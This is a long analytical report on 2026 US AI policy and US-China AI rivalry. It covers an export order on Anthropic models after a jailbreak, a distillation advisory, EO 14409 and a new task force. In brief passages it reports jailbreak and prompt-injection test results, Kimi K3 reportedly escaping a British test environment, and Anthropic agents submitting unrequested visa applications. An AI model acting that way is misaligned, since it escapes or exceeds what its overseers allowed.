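The government reversed the order in two stages, according to the senators' letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office published as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On 26 June, it let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models.

The political events of those eighteen days are clearer than the technical changes. On 18 June, Politico reported that Anthropic and the White House were drafting a common way to score a bypass. The score would depend on how far the bypass got past the safeguards, what abilities it made available and whether it had real effects. Such a scale would have helped a week earlier, when Amazon, Anthropic and the Treasury Secretary had no agreed way to describe how serious the finding was. On 19 June, Axios published an interview in which President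 Trump said he did not regard Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

The senators complained that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had negotiated the outcome in private. It is unclear from their letter whether Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards, officials decided that the bypass was minor, or the two sides came to trust each other more. The senators asked what legal authority officials had for demanding changes to a model under threat of export controls, which suggests they suspected officials had made such demands.

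They also asked how the government would in future distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. By then, officials had influenced another release without a formal order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. Executive Order 14409 provided for a voluntary scheme to review models before release, but the president had signed the order only ten days before the action against Anthropic.

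The senators thought that sudden restrictions would drive customers towards Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the order. The rise shows at most what investors expected, because few customers could have changed suppliers within eighteen days and other news may have affected the price.

### Did the tests lead to the order?

The timing makes it easy to link the tests to the order. Warner spoke on the same day that Jassy called Bessent, and the order came the next afternoon. TechSpot's headline for *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) added "that would explain the ban." Tom's Hardware thought the report helped explain the ban, and Henderson treated the tests as changing what the ban meant.

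None of these accounts cites anyone who said that the tests had prompted the order. Anthropic and the people familiar with Amazon pointed to the bypass. Officials speaking to reporters mentioned the bypass, the list of partners and Amodei's refusal. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), a blog post that compared the rival explanations while the models were still offline, noted that Anthropic had not mentioned the NSA tests.

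The letter Warner signed in August is more telling. It describes the government's concern as a "narrow jailbreak finding" and doesn't mention the tests, although he had heard about them from Rudd and had already spoken about them in public. He therefore knew more than most about any link and had little reason to avoid mentioning it.

The way the order ended also fits badly with the idea that the tests caused it. If officials had acted because Mythos could break into classified systems, repairing Fable's safeguards would not have resolved their concern, because Mythos would have been just as capable afterwards. But Sacks talked from the start about Fable returning once Anthropic had fixed the problem, and the government let foreigners use both models again within three weeks. Rudd had told Warner about the tests by 11 June, and nobody has reported that the NSA asked the government to stop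 Fable's release two days earlier.

A weaker connection is still possible, because officials who had heard Rudd's account might have taken Amazon's warning more seriously. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details that would rule this out, but this idea remains a guess that no public document or named witness supports.

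## American and Chinese security agencies on each other's AI

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. Within days, China's minister of state security named two American models in a warning about danger to Chinese infrastructure. Both sides could point to real technical abilities, and the Americans also described what particular companies had done. Both sides offered much less evidence of what the other government intended.

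### The security dilemma

In the security dilemma, one state's defensive steps alarm another, whose response convinces the first that it was right to worry. The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of it in a 1978 article, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma".

Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending, which tempts each side to move first, and when weapons for attack and defence look alike. A neighbour's fortress causes little alarm because it can't be used to invade, but a tank can be used for either attack or defence.

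AI models that find software flaws meet the second condition almost perfectly. Someone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it, and nothing about the model shows which they will do. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a Chinese official who learns that it has Anthropic's Mythos cannot tell from this alone whether the model is for defense or attack. It is less clear that AI makes attacking easier than defending.

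In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two opposite mistakes. A government can make concessions to an aggressor, which encourages it to demand more, or threaten a frightened rival, which makes it more dangerous. Firmness would avoid the first mistake but lead to the second, so the right policy depends on which kind of rival the government faces.

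Scholars disagree about whether a government can know another's intentions. John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that it cannot, at least with much confidence, because intentions are in leaders' heads, leaders have reasons to lie, and their successors may want something else. Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser argue that a state can reveal peaceful aims by doing something an aggressor would be unwilling to do, such as giving up weapons it would need for an attack.

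The pessimists are right that a state cannot be certain of another's intentions, but a minister deciding on a precaution needs only a probability. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) raises a more practical worry. It examines British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union, and finds that intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from the military capabilities they were already counting, while leaders relied on their personal impressions of the other side. If the same is true of AI, agencies will tend to treat better models as evidence of hostile intent, even when a president has come away from a warm meeting convinced that the other side is friendly.

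### DeepSeek on government devices

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. Taiwan, South Korea and other governments restricted official use at about the same time.

Foster called the security risk unacceptable. She said that DeepSeek collected a great deal of data and that a foreign government could order the company to hand it over, in ways that conflicted with Australian law. DeepSeek's own privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China, and a Chinese law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The Chinese government therefore had the means to obtain what Australian officials typed into the app.

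In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without the users' consent. The regulator did not say that Chinese intelligence had received the data, and Australia published no evidence that it had.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the approach "country-agnostic", and its wording is. But American law also allows the government to compel companies to hand over foreigners' data, and Australian officials continued to use American software. Australia treats the two cases differently because it trusts the intentions of the American government but not those of the Chinese government, which may be sensible given that Australia and the United States are allies.

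The direction was nonetheless easy to justify under the decision rule. Removing one app from government devices has almost no downside, so even a small chance that Chinese spies would read officials' queries was reason enough. The stated grounds apply less well to DeepSeek's downloadable models, which a department could run on its own computers without sending anything to China.

### What American testers found

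In September 2025, CAISSI (then called CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The American models did better on most of the 19 tests, especially in software engineering and hacking.

DeepSeek did worse on security. Its most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Letting such an agent read a company's email would therefore be a serious risk.

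However, these results do not show that anybody in China wanted the models to be insecure. A developer in a hurry could easily neglect safeguards, and a spy planting a weakness would prefer one that routine tests would miss. Weak safeguards can also be useful. According to Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish report drawing on Reuters, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the July 2026 break-in after more restricted American models were less helpful.

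CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models did. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so this is good evidence that Beijing intends to control what its citizens read. The evidence for a plan to influence foreigners is weaker, because they may simply be getting a product made for the Chinese market.

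Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim went further than his testers' results, which covered one Chinese company but no French or Korean models.

### The advisory on copying

The September 2026 advisory concerned distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a better one. The technique is common and often legitimate. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which protects American civilian networks and infrastructure, accused six Chinese companies of using it to extract abilities that American developers had restricted. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

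Most of the advisory describes the companies' alleged conduct in some detail. The companies allegedly reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They are also said to have shared premium accounts among teams of developers and switched to another route when a provider blocked one. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies published no account records, so readers have to take their word for most of this. But American developers have made similar accusations, and Anthropic published its own counts in February 2026.

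Some details are wrong or at least careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and got the end date wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on.

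The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of gathering data. That is a fair warning to anyone who took the figure for the whole cost, but DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

The agencies make a larger claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They put the total at billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than 0.1% of its training data. This comparison somewhat understates the possible effect of copying, because a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can change a model a great deal. But the amount copied does not show how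 much of a model's ability came from copying. Anthropic's counts also ranged from about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to 13 million for MiniMax, so copying was probably not equally important to every company.

The agencies were careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence usage, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and being aware of the copying is much less than directing it. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* noted that the agencies had not said the government approved, but added that readers could infer this. The agencies' wording leaves open whether officials ordered the copying or merely did nothing to stop it.

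A short calculation shows why copying reveals so little about intent. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally probable that Beijing is directing the companies for military purposes and that it is tolerating ordinary commercial behaviour. If the companies would copy American models 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, the discovery that they are copying raises the probability of state direction to

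0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Now suppose investigators found a ministry's order to copy particular hacking abilities. As an invented example, if they would find such an order 50% of the time when Beijing was directing the work and 5% of the time when it was not, the probability that Beijing was directing it would rise from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. The agencies published a great deal of the first kind of evidence but none like this order.

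The agencies also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and hacking capabilities that China might use against the United States and its allies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. This concern would apply even if the Chinese companies had invented everything themselves. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, described the danger in partly commercial terms. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) quotes him urging companies to stop campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American developers.

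The remedies could make the dilemma worse. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, or to move those users to weaker models without telling them. Continuous use at all hours is one sign of copying, but an honest business with automated systems might show it too. American officials can reasonably see these measures as protecting property, but Chinese officials who read the advice will learn that American security agencies have asked American companies to secretly give some Chinese users worse answers.

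### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. His article appeared on 13 September in the magazine of the country's internet regulator. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quotes the Chinese text at length and lists his six risks:

- hostile forces can use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply;
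- AI makes hacking faster, cheaper and more automatic;
- foreign spies can collect more secrets, and careless Chinese users give secrets away by typing them into foreign AI products;
- countries that lead in AI use "national security" as a reason to withhold technology from others;
- laws and regulators fall behind the technology;
- AI is changing warfare, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

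The third risk includes the same worry that led Australia to remove DeepSeek. Each government assumes that the other's spies can access anything its own people type into the other's products.

Under the second risk, Chen wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a new stage in hacking and that AI posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The claim about capability has some support, since British testers had watched Mythos take over a small, poorly defended network. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also gave no probability and did not say which infrastructure was exposed.

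His suspicion had some basis. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos, including in its planning for offensive operations, and Washington had for a time barred all foreign nationals from the model. American officials saw the ban as a way to keep a dangerous tool from an adversary. To Beijing, it could look as though a rival intelligence service had a tool for finding flaws in software that China also uses, while Chinese engineers could not use it to fix those flaws.

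Chen also argues for more AI. In his article, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants a "systemic leap" in China's abilities, with security as the baseline requirement. The article is therefore poor evidence that Beijing wants to slow down.

Other Chinese advisers reason similarly. In November, Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a think tank tied to China's intelligence services, said in a Communist Party newspaper that officials should prepare for the worst possible scenarios. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he accused unnamed countries of using their technological lead to contain their adversaries. He proposed an AI-based national system to detect threats in real time. If American analysts learn of such a system, they may well count it as another Chinese capability.

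### How Washington read the article

Chen's article caught the Trump administration's attention shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. An anonymous American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*). The official may be right, but this is one person's view, and the newspaper did not report its basis.

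The newspaper also said Chen had warned of "runaway" AI capabilities, but none of the six risks, as HK01 lists them, is that AI might escape human control. Most are about what people do with AI. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reported this correctly and noted that Chen put political security at the centre. An American negotiator who had read only about runaway AI might expect Chinese negotiators to have the same fear.

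Chinese policy does address loss of control, but in documents from a different body, the internet regulator. Realtid reports that the regulator's September 2024 safety framework said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later, the regulator added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

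Experts on China disagreed about what the article meant for negotiations. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought Beijing was making clear before the talks that it would not trade political security for an international safety agreement, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China was growing more worried about loss of control and more willing to discuss an agreement. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepted that the Communist Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI, but thought it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want to negotiate about it from a weaker position.

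These readings are partly compatible, because a government can fear an accident and also distrust the people offering to help prevent one. American officials' views were also mixed. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate, and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

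The most common American argument against slowing AI development is that China would get ahead. Trump has made this argument repeatedly, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, made a related one at a forum in September: "You cannot do safety from second place."

The argument depends first on how far behind China is. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CyberScoop gave a similar estimate for open-source models, many of them Chinese. If American developers made no progress during a pause while Chinese developers kept their pace, a three-month pause would reduce a seven-month lead to four months, and a year-long pause would put China five months ahead. The claim is therefore plausible for a long pause by one side but weak for a short one,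 and people who make it seldom specify which kind of pause they mean.

The seven-month gap is an average over many tests, and the gap may be smaller in the areas that matter most to security agencies. According to TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in some hacking tasks, only two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The researchers it cited were referring in part to a new model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. However, distillation may make a model look better on familiar tests than it is at unfamiliar work. All these comparisons also exclude anything that developers in either country have not released.

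The evidence of copying in the advisory on distillation mainly supports the fear that Chinese developers will catch up rapidly, rather than the fear that they will rapidly overtake American ones. If copying American models is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese developers could use a pause to catch up with the best American model, but they would then have no better model to copy. They could still overtake through their own research, but that would mean copying was less essential than the agencies thought.

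The argument also assumes that both countries want the same thing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government policy. Cowhig describes Beijing's "AI Plus" programme, which aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chinese diplomats use this emphasis on adoption to argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances.

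It would be rash to rely on this, because AI Plus also covers scientific research and Chinese developers have frontier ambitions. Jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but mostly have not begun to plan for something far beyond it. This is one person's impression, and companies' goals may change quickly as the technology improves.

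Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that China had rejected the American calls. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the people calling for a slower pace, also wanted to restrict China's chips to widen the American lead, so Beijing's refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to equal limits on both sides. A New York Times opinion writer predicted in November that China would become alarmed and restrain its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, published in the state-run Global Times, called this fiction. The newspaper's editors have to defend government policy, so they would probably have published the same reply whether or not the prediction was right.

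### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By mid-September, officials had still not met. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, later said the first dialogue took place during Xi's visit to Washington that month, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November. Xie called for "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race.

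Officials had yet to settle the details of the channel when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

Three days before the meeting, the journal *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main outlet for theory, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning goes well beyond anything in Chen's list, but it may represent only the journal's view, and it did not call for a slowdown.

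The Shenzhen meeting produced a promise about military AI, but the two governments described it differently. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his remarks and the account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which quoted Xi as saying only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

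Even Bessent's version contains two different rules, and a missile-defence system that fires by itself would break the first but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. (SI, for "superintelligence", is the administration's name for AI in general.) But when Xi met President Biden in November 2024, both governments published a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

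Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. He said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. The incentive to decide faster creates a security dilemma, because each side has to fear that the other will be the first to remove the humans who slow its decisions.

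Trump said afterwards that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but the same week he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government had announced on 16 November that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, to stop Chinese companies from using them there. The rule took effect on the day of the summit, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

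### What would count as evidence of intent

The most useful evidence is behaviour that would be much more likely if a government had one aim than if it had the other. The table applies the same test to Washington and Beijing.

| What a government does | If it mainly wants security | If it is preparing to coerce or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Builds more capable models | Expected | Expected |
| Lets its companies copy foreign models | Quite likely | Quite likely |
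| Says that humans must control AI | Expected | Quite likely, because it costs nothing |
| Hides malicious code in foreign power or water systems | Possible, as a deterrent | Expected |
| Lets foreign inspectors check limits on its own AI | Possible, if the other side does too | Unlikely |

Most of the evidence both sides have published belongs in the first three rows. The strongest American evidence is in the fourth row and has little to do with AI. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had placed themselves inside American energy, water and transport networks, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis. Some of those networks held almost nothing to steal, so ordinary spying was a poor explanation. China denied responsibility and has made its own accusations, including a claim in October 2025 that the NSA had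 hacked the centre that keeps China's official time.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, an American model, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. This is evidence of an intention to spy with AI, but not of a plan to attack infrastructure with it.

To show peaceful intent, a country also has to give something up. It could publish its rules for keeping humans in charge of weapons and let the other side watch an exercise, or accept inspections of its largest data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what a model will do, so a promise to limit computing power may be easier to check. Neither government has offered this, and each could fairly say that going first would be foolish.

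The incident channel could provide an easier test. A laboratory in either country may well have another accident like the one at Hugging Face. According to Realtid, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British test environment in August, so the problem is not confined to American models. A government that reported such an accident to the other before journalists found out would reveal a weakness that an aggressor would rather hide. One report would prove little, but several, including some of accidents nobody else had noticed, would give the rival better evidence of that government's intentions than any speech.

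## An intelligence chief in charge of American AI policy, 2026

At the start of 2026, the US government's main tester of AI models was a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, which published some of its findings. By December, that office had stopped publishing, the National Security Agency (NSA) had the job of deciding in secret which models were dangerously good at hacking, and the director of national intelligence chaired the president's task force on AI. The White House and the security agencies gained control over the advice at the same time, which could bias it in opposite directions. An intelligence agency may exaggerate a threat because it fears blame for missing one, but officials who work for a president opposed to regulation have a reason to play threats down.

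### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and hacking on 21 May 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409.

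The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, CISA and the Defense Department. He doesn't have to consult the Commerce Department, where the civilian testers work, on this threshold, though officials must consult it about the process as a whole.

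Only hacking ability counts towards the label. A model that failed most of the NSA's hacking exercises but could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not receive it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up no equivalent process for biological weapons or loss of control.

The government asks developers to cooperate voluntarily. They can find out whether a model they are building is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The access period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be long before the public can use it. Mitchell described this as 30 days to review models before release, which leaves out both that timing and the fact that 30 days is a maximum. The order states that it does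 not authorise compulsory licensing.

However, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, a developer cannot opt out of the assessment itself. It may also never learn the result, because the NSA only has to share it "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that being labelled "isn't voluntary at all". The label carries no penalty under the order. But ten days after Trump signed the order, his government used export controls against two Anthropic models, so a company could reasonably worry about what officials might do with a bad result.

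Nobody has to publish the test results, the threshold or the names of the covered models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order did not define a covered model and relied on existing budgets. Its analysts thought dangerous models could escape review if developers refused to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. They also warned that hackers might target the government's collection of sensitive details about models.

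The older system was not fully open either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results. The civilian testers could publish when they and their superiors wanted to, but their superiors were free to change their minds.

On 5 June, Trump also directed the security agencies, in memorandum NSPM-11, to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA therefore both assesses and uses these models. An agency that relies on a model for its own hacking might prefer that fewer people have it, or that fewer people know what it can do. No public evidence shows that this has affected an NSA assessment, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

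### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed the order that made "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI. The order changes no statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice-chairs are:

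- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Hindustan Times adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and lists Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

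Clayton has an unusual background for an intelligence chief. He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and had his Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post only in July 2026. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he cited finance as an example for AI because financial regulators had developed ways of modelling risk together with the industry. MeriTalk (2026) reports that in October he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Huntington's description of the pessimistic army officer fits him poorly, given this background, though he still depends on the intelligence agencies for much of what he knows about threats.

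The White House has released little about the task force's charter, so its contents are known mainly from press reports. According to the Hindustan Times, the group will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. Its report to Trump will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. This is a much wider scope than that of the June order, which was concerned with hacking.

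Reports differ on when the task force's 120 days began. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* cites a Wall Street Journal report of the 120-day limit from 3 October, a day before the announcement. Trump's post set no timeline. MeriTalk mentions the limit next to the founding date of 4 October. If the count began then, the recommendations would be due on 1 February 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the period started on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, so they would be due on 12 February. The later date is more likely, because Stan ties it to a particular event and MeriTalk does not state that the count began on 4 October.

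### A risk study and a reporting system

At that first meeting, the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The study will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability", which presumably includes loss of control.

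It makes sense for a group led by an intelligence chief to ask scientists for a second opinion, but the two bodies overlap. Sacks now serves on the president's technology advisory council, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so he may help write a study for a task force he also takes part in. He has warned that overzealous testing could hold back innovation. That view is legitimate, but his role in both bodies makes the study less independent of the people who asked for it.

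Michael is also building a system for AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They already had an example in Anthropic, whose AI agents, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk cites, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

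It is unclear whether reporting will become compulsory. MeriTalk writes that the task force is considering this, and the charter reportedly proposes to examine it. But the White House said the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Two House Democrats doubted that the group would achieve much. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise.

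A good reporting system could still be the task force's most useful product, because advisers on loss of control have few recorded incidents to work from. Outside researchers would benefit only if the government shared some of the reports with them.

### Auditors by the end of December

Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September, and task force members met them on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each was to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it would stop the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They would also "aim"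 to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These dates make it easier to check whether companies are following the accord, for example by seeing whether each has an auditor on 1 January. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the White House's published commitments do not include making the audits public.

The same White House statement included a security assessment about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat."

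The reassurance, like the Five Eyes warning in June, came without a probability or a confidence level. It would be true whether the discoveries endangered a few systems immediately or nearly all systems in two years. Officials may have excellent reasons not to describe an unrepaired weakness, but the public has to take the reassurance on trust, and some of the companies that endorsed it may have made the discoveries themselves.

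### The civilian testers

CAISSI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. It receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press.

The centre's new director, Collin Burns, left in April after less than a week. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the standards institute, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software flaws, but did not name the centre among the participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

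In June, the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited people familiar with the matter who said that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new order. They also said that the White House had made the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

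The accounts of what happened to the centre are not equally well supported:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fall resigned and Raman is acting head | A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* |
| The White House forced Burns out over his past work at Anthropic | Press reports citing unnamed people |
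| The centre stopped publishing assessments | The Associated Press reports this as fact, and members of Congress asked about it in August |
| Cairncross and others ordered the halt | Unnamed people; a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but did not address the claim |
| Three senior staff will move to the White House | One unnamed White House official, who spoke to The Information |
| Staff must report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, who spoke to the Associated Press |

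The last two claims may describe the same arrangement. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the first in October and added that the three officials would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Associated Press published the second in November. Its two sources had left the government, so they may have heard this from former colleagues. The October source worked in the White House and had no obvious motive to embarrass it, which makes closer control fairly believable. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

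The explanation that the halt was temporary has become less convincing. The last deadlines in the June order fell on 1 August, and the centre was still not publishing in November, although the work may have run late. No source claims that the White House has changed a test result, but critics fear that it might alter or soften findings in future.

The centre was already involved in politics before the reported move. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew conclusions about foreign AI that went beyond his testers' results. About six months before the reported move, according to Reuters, he also invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

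OpenAI lobbied policymakers to preserve the centre's role and give it more money. This is some evidence that the centre's work was competent, but companies also had a reason to prefer it to the NSA. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that developers might worry about security officials calling their models risky and delaying their release.

### The British institute

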